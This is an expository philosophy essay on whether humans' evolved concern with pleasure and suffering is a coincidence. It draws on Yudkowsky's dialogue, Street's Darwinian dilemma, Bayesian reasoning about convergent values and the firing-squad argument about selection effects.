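# Is It a Coincidence That Humans Care About Pleasure and Suffering? Evolution, Selection and the Origin of Values

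## What the question asks

Whether it is a coincidence that humans care about pleasure and suffering is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what value is and how anyone could know about it. It is also a question about evolution, because natural selection is much of the reason humans care about anything. Natural selection has no feelings and no aims. A gazelle caught by a lion keeps feeling pain long after the pain can affect how many young it leaves. Yet the same process produced animals that comfort strangers, give their pets anaesthetics and think their own happiness is worth having.

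Many people find this lucky. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), a well-known dialogue by the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents this feeling and a reply to it. A more worried reader wrote to AskPhilosophers (2006), a website where philosophers answer questions from the public. The reader said that altruism and social instinct plainly evolved for survival, so it seemed "a bit of a stretch" that humans had arrived "by fluke" at values that match what really matters.

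### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection happens when members of a population differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those differences affect reproduction. Traits that help their bearers leave offspring then become more common. The fitness of a trait or gene is its expected contribution to later generations, relative to its rivals.

The word "expected" matters because a very fit animal may still die in a landslide before it reproduces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* reports wide agreement among philosophers of biology that an organism's fitness is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. If fitness meant the number of offspring an organism actually left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. The average number of offspring doesn't fully capture fitness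 either. Suppose one type of organism leaves two offspring in every generation and another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but after two generations a founder of the steady type has four grandchildren and a founder of the variable type has three.

A gene spreads by leaving more copies than the alternatives, which can happen even while the whole population shrinks, and Yudkowsky points out that a species can evolve its way to extinction. Happiness could affect selection only by changing what animals did, and through that how many descendants they left.

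### Three matches

A person who says "how lucky that evolution made us care about the right things" may have any of three matches in mind.

- **Human values and the asker's own values.** A woman reads that parents all over the world get up at night for a crying baby. This pleases her, because she would get up too and thinks that a parent should.
- **Human values and independent value.** Nearly everyone thinks it bad when a child breaks an arm and lies in pain. Perhaps it is bad, and would be bad even if nobody minded. If so, human opinion agrees on this point with a fact that does not depend on human opinion.
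- **What feels good and what helped ancestors survive.** Ripe fruit tastes sweet, and it also gave energy to ancestors who often ran short of it.

Each of these needs its own explanation. Biology can explain why fruit tastes good. Animals that liked sugar ate more of it, and when food was scarce they left more young. Biologists might call sweetness a proxy, something an animal seeks because it went with fitness in the past. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) states the general expectation that selection should leave brains whose beliefs and values together produce roughly the behaviour of a creature that wanted many descendants and saw the world accurately. This expectation holds only for the environments in which the selection took place. Where cake is easy to buy, a taste for sugar may no longer help a person survive.

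The woman reading about babies needs a different explanation, which is mostly that she is human too. She shares her ancestry, and probably much of her upbringing, with the parents she reads about. If she compares her values only with themselves, they will of course agree.

Neither explanation shows whether the pain of the child with the broken arm is bad in itself. A reader could accept a biologist's complete account of why injuries hurt and why adults run to help, and still wonder whether the pain was bad. Conversely, being sure that pain is bad in itself doesn't explain why injury hurts and sugar tastes good. Much of the argument about evolution and value goes wrong because people explain one match when the question is about another.

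### Realism and antirealism

Human values can match independent value only if independent value exists, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, sets out the positions in terms of evaluative attitudes, which are states of being for or against something. They range from a bird's urge to feed its chicks to a person's considered judgement that she owes a friend an apology. Value realism is the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes. Value antirealism is the view that what is good or bad depends in the end on those attitudes.

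Antirealists can accept that people are sometimes wrong about value. On one version of antirealism, a man has a reason to stop drinking if he would conclude that he does after thinking everything through, even if he now denies it. Antirealists deny that anything has value independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would reach on reflection.

Realists can agree that facts about value depend partly on people's attitudes. Street gives the example of Hitler, who would not have been depraved had he wanted peace and universal human rights. But realists hold that, given what he did want, he was depraved regardless of what anyone, including Hitler himself, thought of his character.

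There are two broad kinds of realist. Naturalists identify facts about value with some kind of natural fact, much as chemists identify water with H2O, so value can be a cause. Non-naturalists think that facts about value are of their own kind and cause nothing. If they are right, the badness of pain cannot have caused any animal to think pain bad, and any agreement between that judgment and the fact needs another explanation. Street argues that no kind of realist has a good one. The puzzle is milder for antirealists, who think there is no wholly independent standard for human values to match.

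### When a match is a coincidence

Suppose two clocks at opposite ends of a railway platform both show ten past four. If one radio signal sets them both, their agreement is no coincidence. If one clock keeps good time and the other stopped last winter at ten past four, their agreement is a coincidence. A passenger who glances up at that minute can't tell which case it is, but changing the time would show the difference. Moving the radio signal forward five minutes would move both clocks, whereas moving the working clock forward five minutes would leave the stopped one where it was.

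In an old example from 1696, Leibniz used two clocks to ask how soul and body stay in agreement. He listed three ways the clocks might agree perfectly: they might act on each other, a workman might keep correcting them, or their maker might have built them so accurately that they never drift apart. He left out chance, presumably because he had in mind clocks that always agree.

A coincidence, then, is a match between two things that no common cause, causal link or other connection explains. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, turned the underlying thought into a principle. Two lamps in a room go out at the same moment, runs an example that Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes from him, and people look for a blown fuse because two bulbs are unlikely to fail together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*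 (2020) gives the exact form. If events A and B happen together more often than their separate probabilities would lead one to expect, so that

p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B),

then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event causes both.

The same entry discusses Reichenbach's case of a travelling theatre company whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights. Suppose they eat tainted food on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on others, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. The tainted food accounts for the whole excess. Once we know whether the food was tainted, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's.

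A shared cause does not always remove a coincidence. Bhogal (2022), in *What's the coincidence in debunking?*, imagines two people who each toss a coin once a day in their own homes and always get the same result. The Big Bang is a cause of every toss, but the agreement is still a coincidence. Counting only recent or important causes does not solve the problem. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, adapts an example by the philosopher Lando and describes a child who throws a wooden aeroplane so hard that it splits in the air. The two halves land on pianos on different balconies, and both strike an A. The throw is a recent and important cause of both notes, yet it seems to be a coincidence that they are the same. Philosophers disagree about what exactly is missing in such cases. Under the definition, a common cause removes a coincidence when it explains why the two things match, and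 it can explain each of them separately without doing that.

Philosophers also disagree about how remarkable a match must be to count as a coincidence. Bhogal requires a striking match, such as forty heads in a row. De Rizzo also counts dull ones, such as the fact that he washed his hands while the Queen was walking her dogs. This disagreement matters little for values, because a match between what humans happen to care about and what is valuable independently of them would be striking by anyone's standard.

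Evolution can itself be the missing connection. In the eighteenth century the doctor John Arbuthnot found that male births in London had outnumbered female births in each of the previous 82 years. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, Bhogal writes in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation* that a separate physical history of every birth would make the run look like an enormous coincidence. The evolutionary explanation is much better. Selection tends to produce equal numbers of the sexes at maturity, and more boys than girls die in infancy, so selection favors more boys at birth. Selection connects sweetness with energy in a similar way. Whether anything connects human values with independent value is far more contentious.

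### Luck, contingency and convergence

In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a reader asks whether the universe was "terribly unlikely and therefore terribly lucky" to have produced human-like values. "Lucky" can mean improbable, which is a claim about causes (that earlier conditions gave the outcome a low chance of happening), or fortunate, which is a judgment that the outcome is good by some standard. Inferring that an outcome is fortunate because it was improbable therefore needs an argument.

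An outcome's being improbable doesn't make it fortunate, and a fortunate outcome need not be improbable. Any particular order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has about one chance in 8 × 10⁶⁷, but that doesn't make the order good. Protection from a vaccine that works for nearly everyone who takes it is both fortunate and likely. How likely natural selection was to produce creatures who care about suffering is therefore a separate question from what makes that outcome good, and answering it requires evidence about evolution. Yudkowsky's reply in the same discussion addresses what makes the outcome good. He says that humans judge the path evolution took by the values they got from it, which leaves open how likely that path was.

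Human values are contingent if they would have been different had human history been different. Street imagines humans evolving more like lions. Males would often have felt that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and females would not have held it against them for long. Had humans evolved more like the social insects, they might have cared overwhelmingly for the community and valued their own survival only so far as it was useful to the community. Street claims that people's considered judgements would also have differed, in loosely corresponding ways, but not that people simply endorse their instincts.

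Convergence, by contrast, is the tendency of separately evolved agents to arrive at the same values. Vallström (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, claims that agents tend to converge on cooperation because anything that evolves, including artificial intelligence, comes under the same pressure to cooperate. Both ideas are matters of degree. Care for kin might appear in almost every social species that could reflect on its values, while who counts as kin, and how much, varied greatly.

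People often conclude, without noticing the step, that a contingent value must be arbitrary. A value is arbitrary if nothing justifies it over the alternatives. A student may believe Pythagoras's theorem only because her parents happened to choose one school over another. Her belief is contingent, but it isn't arbitrary, because the theorem has a proof. Conversely, a donkey whose nervous system always sends it to the left of two identical bales of hay chooses reliably but arbitrarily. Realists and antirealists disagree about what could justify a value as a proof justifies a theorem, and some philosophers doubt that anything could. The history of a value does not by itself settle which of these views is right.

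## Why almost any observer would find its own values fortunate

*The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* argues that people who feel lucky to have human values are judging those values by the same values. Creatures with quite different values would have felt much the same about theirs. If so, the feeling would have arisen whatever values evolution had produced.

### The argument in steps

In the dialogue, one of two unnamed speakers keeps asking how a mindless universe could produce creatures capable of love, and the other replies each time that there is no mystery. Mothers love their children because children carry their mothers' genes. Friendship with non-relatives benefited hunter-gatherers, who dealt with the same people repeatedly and needed allies.

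The first speaker then raises harder cases, such as Gandhi. The second speaker answers that Gandhi believed complicated propositions about what should be done, and acted on them. The first speaker objects that this could explain any behaviour, which seems a fair complaint. The second speaker replies that humans evolved to argue about what should be done, and that their arguments drew on inborn fairness and empathy and a liking for simple principles, until somebody arrived at "you should not hurt people" with no exceptions.

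Even after these explanations, the first speaker is still amazed that humans are so much nicer than the process that made them, which lets elephants starve when they run out of teeth. A single twinge of empathy is enough to make humans nicer than that process. The second speaker's reply is the core of the dialogue, and it has five steps.

1. Natural selection produced minds that value many things besides the spread of their genes.
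2. When those minds judge what natural selection produced, they judge by their own values.
3. By those values, a creature that cares about love and happiness is a splendid result, so they marvel at it.
4. Had natural selection produced minds with other values, those minds would have marvelled at some other result.
5. So the marvelling does not point to any coincidence that needs explaining.

Yudkowsky supports the first step by arguing that natural selection was far too crude to copy its own criterion into a brain, and instead gave brains a large collection of separate wants. The dialogue speculates about where particular wants came from, suggesting for instance that humans like flowers because healthy flowers marked fertile land. Its readers added more stories, including one in which music began as hunters' preparation for the hunt. Other readers dismissed these as guesswork. The argument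 would hold even if every story were false, because it requires only that some causal process gave people their values and that people now want things other than descendants.

In the 2008 text of *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, the last step is the second speaker's conclusion that what seems like too much coincidence "is really no coincidence at all". In the later text, the last step is that people are wondering at the fact that "your values coincide with themselves". The later wording is clearer, because a coincidence requires two things that match, and here the values are only being compared with themselves.

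The fourth step is easiest to see with an example. In a discussion of another of Yudkowsky's essays, a reader brought up the kzinti, a warlike science fiction species whose ideal world has strict hierarchies and duels to the death. A thoughtful kzin could look back on its species' bloody and mindless past and marvel that such a process had produced creatures able to appreciate a good duel.

The claim that almost any observer would approve of its own values is safer than the claim that it would be amazed by them. A creature that wanted only to have as many descendants as possible would approve of its values but have little reason to find them surprising, since it would want to spread its genes and the process that produced it spreads genes. Humans are amazed because they see a contrast between the process and the product, and because they are capable of amazement. Some minds might not be.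 Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a machine that wants only paperclips and takes whichever action leads to the most of them. The general claim is therefore about self-endorsement, which is an agent's approval of its own values when it judges them by those same values.

### The ghost of perfect emptiness

The first speaker tries again. Even if any creature would praise its own values, isn't it still amazing that the world produced creatures who praise love rather than hate?

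Yudkowsky answers that this question introduces an imaginary onlooker, which he calls "a ghost of perfect emptiness". If a being with no preferences looked at the Earth from outside, it wouldn't care whether humans were kind or cruel, so it would see nothing lucky in their kindness. If the ghost did prefer kindness, its agreement with humanity would be an enormous coincidence, because nothing connects the two. Yudkowsky thinks that people who feel the luck have unknowingly given the ghost their own preferences while believing that it has none. The mistake is easy to make because most of their friends share those preferences.

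The first speaker then suggests that even an empty ghost might value art because it keeps creating new complexity, and altruism because it gives life a meaning beyond selfishness. But a being with no preferences would not prefer complexity or meaning either. Yudkowsky says that these are just different principles, not first principles. He responds similarly to the idea that a hidden designer steered evolution towards love, since one would then have to ask how the designer came to like love.

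Towards the end, the first speaker suggests that if the arrival of love was not a physical miracle, it was at least a "moral miracle", something immensely surprising and wonderful on a moral level. The second speaker accepts the phrase, so long as it means a miracle only from the point of view of the morality that evolution produced. Yudkowsky therefore still judges the outcome wonderful, but he rejects the idea that something in the course of nature calls for a special explanation. He says love had to come from something that was not love, just as the first thing that copied itself had no parent.

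One reader of the dialogue agreed with nearly all of it but still called love "sort of a lucky thing", since nothing guarantees that intelligent beings will have anything that feels so good. Anyone can feel lucky in this way without supposing a ghost, by comparing the actual world with other ways things might have gone and judging them by human standards. None of the five steps shows how likely those alternatives were.

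### Hanson's question

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, Robin Hanson asked whether the universe had been "terribly lucky" to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky argues that a future that didn't inherit human morality in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. For example, a mind with nearly every human value but no dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. If leaving out a single value can do so much damage, then good values are a small fraction of the values that minds could have.

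Hanson, who disagreed with Yudkowsky, suggested that, rather than humans being lucky, good values only become unlikely after humans. Both answers look awkward. If good values are a small target, evolution seems to have needed luck to hit it. If it didn't need luck, the target may be bigger than Yudkowsky thinks, and later processes might hit it too.

Yudkowsky replied that he had already discussed this moral miracle and said it "isn't really a miracle at all", because people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them. Similarly, an archer who paints the target around the arrow after it lands will always have hit the centre, however small the target.

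This reply also shows how Yudkowsky can be calm about the past and worried about the future without contradicting himself. People who look back judge the process that gave them their values by those same values, so they almost automatically approve of it. Later events had no part in forming those values and can fail to meet them.

Another commenter pointed out that a species evolving the particular values humans have is a different event from a species liking whatever values it evolved. The exchange had conflated the two. Yudkowsky's reply implies that the second is nearly certain, but it has no bearing on how likely the first is.

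Hanson did not change his mind. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of artificial intelligence, he wrote that joy and happiness are likely to be common among minds. If he is right, a process that produces minds would often produce some that care about something humans recognise as good, so there would be less luck to explain. Judging whether he is right requires evidence about which values evolution tends to produce.

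### Praise for an Englishman

A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue compared it to a song in *H.M.S. Pinafore*, Gilbert and Sullivan's 1878 comic opera. In the song, the ship's crew praise a sailor, Ralph Rackstraw, for being English. In the lyrics, reprinted in the blog post *Pinaforeiana* (2010), he might have been a Russian, a Frenchman, a Turk, a Prussian or an Italian, but "in spite of all temptations / To belong to other nations" he remains an Englishman. The reader added that one can imagine a very similar song in French.

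The joke is partly that Ralph was never tempted to be born in Prussia, so the crew are praising him for something he did not do. It is also that the crew are English themselves, and being English seems such an achievement to them because they judge it by English standards. A person who congratulates humanity on having come to value happiness rather than duels is in much the same position.

Another reader preferred a comparison from the writer Douglas Adams, in which a puddle marvels at how perfectly its hole fits it. The puddle and the hole are separate things that match because the water took the hole's shape. This is closer to the match between sweetness and energy, where selection shaped a taste to fit the surroundings. In Yudkowsky's argument, however, as in the *Pinafore* case, the standard is the same as the thing being judged.

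The comparison persuades partly because most people already believe that no nationality is better than another. Two doctors trained in rival schools of medicine might each be grateful for having gone to the right one, and express that gratitude in the same words. Yet one school's treatments could cure people while the other's don't. Because everyone would feel fortunate about their own side, the feeling is poor evidence that their side is right, but this doesn't show that there is nothing to be right about.

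### Evolved motives that people would rather lose

People don't always approve of all their values, and some wish to be rid of one. A commenter under *Value is Fragile* gave the example of hostility to outsiders. Humans seem to be most strongly motivated when they have somebody to fear and hate. This hostility is as much a product of evolution as love is, but the commenter thought most people in that discussion would do away with it if they could.

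Another reader asked whether this meant giving up special care for family, friends and lovers too. The commenter saw no need for that, because a person can favour her friends without automatically suspecting strangers. The reader then warned that cutting out a large part of one's personality for practical benefits can be a loss. The commenter answered that hatred clashed almost constantly with things the commenter valued more, such as rationality and a wider altruism, and that this was the reason to give it up, rather than the practical benefits.

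That answer preserves much of Yudkowsky's argument. People reject hostility by appealing to other values, and those values also have an evolutionary history. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says the same of moral change in general, claiming that people drop an old rule because it conflicts with a higher rule they already hold.

Someone who cares about a thing in the world has a reason to keep caring, because that thing would be worse off if they stopped. A mother who cares about her children can imagine a future in which she no longer does and they go without supper. She minds this now, so she doesn't want to stop caring. Hatred, taken alone, works the same way. A man's hatred of his neighbours gives him a reason to keep hating them, since otherwise they might escape the harm he wishes on them. If he gives up his hatred, it is because other things he cares about outweigh it.

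Some wants give us even less reason to keep them. One participant in the same discussion called the human taste for salt and sugar an accident of history and would have traded it for more interesting tastes without much hesitation. This makes sense, because a person wants sugar because she enjoys it, and if she stopped enjoying it, she would lose nothing that the craving gave her reason to protect.

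Not every observer clearly endorses its own values. A man might be raised to think pleasure is sinful but love to dance. On Saturday night he sees his guilt as a childish leftover, and on Sunday morning he sees the dancing as a weakness. If he never settles on one view, there is no answer to whether he endorses his values. A principle can also undermine itself. One reader noted that a person who took respect for other people's values far enough couldn't put her own first, even against somebody who kills for pleasure. And a gazelle presumably has no opinion about its own wants.

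So agents strongly tend to endorse their own values if they can reflect on them and those values are mostly consistent. This is why the claim has to be about "almost any" observer. Such an agent approves of the values it still holds after criticizing them, which may be many fewer than evolution gave it.

A realist may reply that people who turn against hatred have recognised through reason that it is bad. Yudkowsky would say that their empathy outweighed their hostility. Their behaviour fits both explanations, so the example doesn't support one over the other.

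### Whether the argument needs antirealism

One reader observed that replacing "love" with "theistic spirituality" throughout the dialogue would give an equally good case for passing religion on to later generations. Another said the same reasoning would work for any prejudice. These objections are damaging if the dialogue was meant to defend human values. A third reader replied, I think correctly, that it is mostly an explanation of those values, and that its recommendation, if it makes one, is to keep the parts of human psychology that people really want to keep.

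The first four steps are neutral between realism and antirealism. A realist who thinks cruelty is bad regardless of how anyone feels about it can agree that evolved minds judge by evolved values. She can also agree that a cruel species would have considered its own cruelty fortunate, though she would add that the species would have been wrong.

She should stop at the fifth step, because showing that human values are bound to agree with themselves doesn't address whether they match whatever is valuable independently of them. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when his second speaker allows that the question about luck might make sense if beauty were a great light in the sky, shining from outside humans. To get from "people would have marvelled anyway" to "there is nothing to explain", he has to deny that there is any such light.

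He has a separate argument for denying it. Humans came to like flowers through a long history of bees, fertile land and food. For flowers to also be beautiful by some independent standard would be "far too much coincidence". Yudkowsky therefore sees no coincidence in human values agreeing with themselves, but an enormous one in their supposed agreement with anything beyond humanity. The second claim is a short debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief loses its support because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. Street's paper contains a much fuller version. The argument is only as strong as the claim that nothing connects the causes of human values to the independent standard.

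The second speaker also asks why anyone should pay attention to a standard beyond humanity, even if there were one. A realist can answer fairly directly that if a child's pain really is bad, its badness is already a reason to stop it, and we don't need a further reason to care about that reason.

People might cite their sense of having been lucky enough to land on the right values as evidence for realism. Self-endorsement weakens that evidence, but it does not by itself support antirealism.

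### Minds that no argument would move

When the first speaker tries to win over the ghost, the reply is that there are "no universally compelling arguments". Yudkowsky had defended this premise a few weeks before the dialogue in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), which builds on the vast range of possible minds he described in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*.

He begins by counting the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such specifications, so a claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false. For any argument, however convincing, there is therefore probably some possible mind that rejects it.

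The counting is suggestive but does not prove the point, because a claim can be true of infinitely many things, as "divisible by two" is of the even numbers. Yudkowsky's second argument is stronger, and it starts from the fact that a mind is a physical system. Suppose a transistor in one mind puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind in which a tiny man climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. No argument can prevent this, because whether an argument compels a mind depends on how the mind works.

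An older source for the idea is Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts it and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles can keep adding premises forever without forcing the Tortoise to accept Z. In *Created Already in Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky concludes that a mind must already be disposed to move from premises to conclusions before any argument can persuade it.

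He extends the lesson to action by inventing the word "fuzzle". A mind might believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle and that there is a toddler on the tracks, and still do nothing. It will act only if it is built so that judging an action to be fuzzle makes the mind do it. Without that design, adding the belief that acting on fuzzle is itself fuzzle won't make it act.

A realist can accept all this, because it applies to mathematics and science just as much as to morality. Carroll's Tortoise refused a step in a proof from Euclid. In Yudkowsky's own example, somebody has drawn four red balls and one white one from a barrel. A standard rule for learning from such draws gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. A mind with different starting assumptions could follow the laws of probability just as faithfully and arrive at 2/7. Their disagreement doesn't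 mean there is no fact about what is in the barrel. Likewise, there may be possible minds that no evidence could persuade that the Earth is old, but that doesn't affect its age. If unpersuadable minds don't cast doubt on facts about mathematics and science, they don't by themselves cast doubt on facts about value.

Antirealists have a good rejoinder, which came up when LessWrong readers argued over the premise. No argument in any subject is universally compelling in the sense of persuading every possible mind. But physics seems to have arguments that would persuade every mind that is sane and intelligent enough, and a mind that is wrong about poison may drink it and die. By contrast, a highly intelligent being that cared only about paperclips could apparently master physics, do very well in the world, and remain unmoved by every argument for kindness.

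Much then depends on what "sane" means. If a sane mind is defined as one that accepts the right arguments, it is trivially true that sane minds accept them, and a moralist could just as easily define sane minds as kind. Under a better definition, offered by one participant, a sane mind is one that tends to form true beliefs from many different bodies of evidence. It follows that a sane mind respects logic, because logic works. Whether it also cares about suffering depends on whether there are truths about value for it to find, which is the point in dispute.

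A middle position does not require an argument about value to start from nothing. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), a blog essay on moral realism, proposes asking how much about value people can derive from how little, and whether beliefs about value converge or diverge as people understand the world better. These questions concern minds that already care about something and are still learning.

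## What can be inferred from approving of one's own values

A person who feels lucky to have human values is treating her approval of them as evidence that something steered evolution toward them, or at least that evolution tends to produce them. This evidence is probably weak, because almost any reflective agent would approve of its own values. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, shows how weak it is and what evidence would be stronger.

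### Bayes' rule

A drawer holds nine fair dice and one loaded die that always lands on six. A girl takes one out without looking and rolls a six. Before the roll, the odds that she had the loaded die were 1 to 9. The loaded die was certain to show a six and a fair die had one chance in six, so a six was six times as probable with the loaded die. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the old odds by six to get new odds of 6 to 9, a 40% chance. A second six with the same die would make the odds 36 to 9, an 80% chance.

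For any two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and any evidence E, the rule is

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)],

where the upright bar means "given". The last fraction is the odds before the evidence came in, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The fraction in the middle, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. When it equals 1, the odds stay where they were. If the girl had noticed only that her die landed with some face up, she would have learned nothing about which die she had, since every die does that.

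### A thousand value systems

In a simple hypothetical case, evolution could have given a reflective species any one of 1,000 value systems. One hypothesis is that the process was unaimed, and each system was equally likely. The other is that it was aimed, meaning that something made good values more likely than bad ones. The process could be aimed in this sense without anyone directing it. If kindness is good, for example, it would be enough that social life tends to favour kindness.

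Suppose that anyone who holds one of these value systems would approve of it on reflection. A member of the species who reflects on her values is then certain to approve of them, whether or not the process was aimed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her approval should not change her odds that the process was aimed. This doesn't show that the process was unaimed, and any other reason she had to think it was aimed is as good as before.

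In practice, some value systems contain conflicts, like that of the man who loves dancing but believes that pleasure is sinful. Suppose instead that an unaimed process produces a self-approving system 60% of the time and an aimed one does so 95% of the time, perhaps because good values conflict with each other less. The ratio is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so someone who gave the aimed hypothesis a 10% chance should raise that to about 15%. This is some evidence, but the ratio for a single six in the drawer of dice example was nearly four times as large.

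She would have learned more from disapproval. On these numbers, 40% of unaimed processes and only 5% of aimed ones produce a species that rejects its own values on reflection, so a species that did so would have evidence of 8 to 1 against any aim. Humans more or less approve of their values, but so would most species produced by an unaimed process.

Approval from more people doesn't add much evidence either. The second six counted as much as the first because the two rolls were independent. Eight billion people's approvals are far from independent because they share an ancestry and most of their values, so once one person has approved, the next is almost certain to approve too.

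A defender of the feeling might cite, as evidence beyond her approval of her values, the fact that they include wanting suffering to stop. To work out how probable that was on the hypothesis that her values were aimed at what is good, she has to know whether wanting suffering to stop is good. If she judges this by her own values, she is again relying only on her approval of them. She needs a reason that doesn't rest on the values whose origin is in question, and realists and antirealists disagree about whether anyone could have one.

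### Whether evolution favours one outcome

Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe was unlikely to produce human-like values. They would be likely if evolution tended to converge on them. The human case can seem like at least one piece of evidence for such convergence.

Keep the 1,000 systems. Without convergence, each has one chance in a thousand. With convergence, one system arises 80% of the time and the other 999 share the remaining 20% equally, but nobody knows which system is the favoured one. A biologist looks at a single species, humans, and labels its values system 417. Without convergence, the chance of that result was 0.001. With convergence, there was one chance in a thousand that 417 was the favoured system and so arose 80% of the time, and otherwise it was one of the 999 that share the 20%. The total is

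(1/1000 × 0.8) + (999/1000 × 0.2/999) = 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001.

The result is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it supports neither over the other. Any system could have been the favoured one, and none would have surprised the biologist.

But he has learned something about the case in which there is convergence. Convergence gives the result a probability of 0.001, and 0.0008 of that comes from the case in which 417 is favoured. So if there is convergence, the chance that it is on human values is now 80%. He can be fairly confident that if evolution has a usual outcome, humans are an example of it. People can easily mistake this for the claim that evolution has a usual outcome, which he has gained no reason to believe.

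A second species would make a large difference. Suppose it evolved its values separately and also ended up with system 417. Under convergence, the probability that both species have the favoured system is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the chance that they share one of the others is small enough to ignore. Without convergence, the second species would have one chance in a thousand of matching the first. The match therefore favours convergence by 0.64 to 0.001, or 640 to 1. A biologist who had thought convergence only 1% likely should now think it about 87% likely. If the two species had different values, that would count against convergence, but by less than 3 to 1, because even a strongly convergent process produces two different results 36% of the time.

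The figure of 640 holds only if the lineages are independent. Two human societies are not independent, and neither are humans and chimpanzees, whose common ancestor already had a brain with likes and dislikes. Separate lineages with anything like values are harder to find. The search for them would also be biased if people credited a creature with values only when those values looked familiar, because every creature they counted would then have values like theirs, whether or not evolution converges on the same values.

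The tie can also be broken with evidence from only one species. Suppose a biologist works out from general facts about learning and cooperation, without drawing on the human case, that system 417 should be favoured. Her theory gives the human result a probability of 0.8 against 0.001, a ratio of 800 to 1. But if she had picked 417 because humans have it, a rival could have built an equally plausible theory around system 416 had humans turned out that way. If 1,000 such theories, each favouring a different system, start out equally probable, the human result makes one of them 800 times more probable and cuts each of the others to about a fifth of its earlier probability, so their combined probability doesn't change. Every theorist of evolution already knows how humans turned out, so it is hard to be sure that such a theory was independent.

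### The firing squad

A selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes could have been observed, or observed in that way. In an example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, a fisherman notices that every fish he has caught is longer than ten centimetres. His catch doesn't show that the lake has no smaller fish, because they would slip through his net.

An observer's own existence can limit what they find, as the net does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* gives location as an example. Even if only a tiny fraction of places can support life, living things should not be surprised to find themselves in one, because they could not have found themselves anywhere else.

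Philosophers have argued longest about this kind of inference in connection with physics. Many physicists think life depends delicately on the constants of nature. If the strong nuclear force, which binds atomic nuclei, had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all the hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. If it had been weaker by a similar amount, few if any elements heavier than hydrogen would have formed. Some people infer that a designer set the constants, and others that there are very many universes with different constants. Both inferences use Bayes' rule and assume that constants suitable for life would be very improbable by chance, but much less improbable given a designer or many universes.

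The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that this overlooks a selection effect. We could not exist unless the constants were suitable. Given that we exist, suitable constants have a probability of 1 whether or not there is a designer, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the constants are evidence for neither hypothesis. On this view, because nobody could have observed unsuitable constants, we have no reason to look for an explanation of suitable ones.

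John Leslie's firing squad story, published in 1989, is the best-known reply to this way of thinking. A prisoner expects to die, but the marksmen fire and he finds himself alive. He would be foolish to dismiss his survival as unsurprising just because he wouldn't be there to wonder about it if he had died.

Suppose there are twelve marksmen, each of whom misses by accident one time in ten. All twelve would miss by accident only once in a trillion executions, but they would almost certainly all miss if they had agreed to spare the prisoner. That makes twelve misses about a trillion times more likely if there was a plot than if there wasn't. So even if the prisoner had thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance of a plot to save him, he should now think the odds are about a million to one that there was.

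Jonathan Weisberg's *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) traces Sober's mistake to a confusion about what a reasoner should treat as background. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the conditional statement "if we exist, the constants must be right" fully captures the selection effect. Sober also treated our existence as background. The prisoner may assume that if he is alive, the marksmen missed, but not that he is alive, because the probability of his survival depends on what the marksmen intended.

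The philosopher Matthew Kotzen proposed treating facts about how an observation came about as part of the evidence rather than as background. This one rule covers both the fisherman and the prisoner. Any fish caught in a net with wide holes will be long, whatever lives in the lake, so the catch is not evidence about small fish. The prisoner's chance of surviving, however, depended on what the marksmen intended, so his survival is evidence about their intentions.

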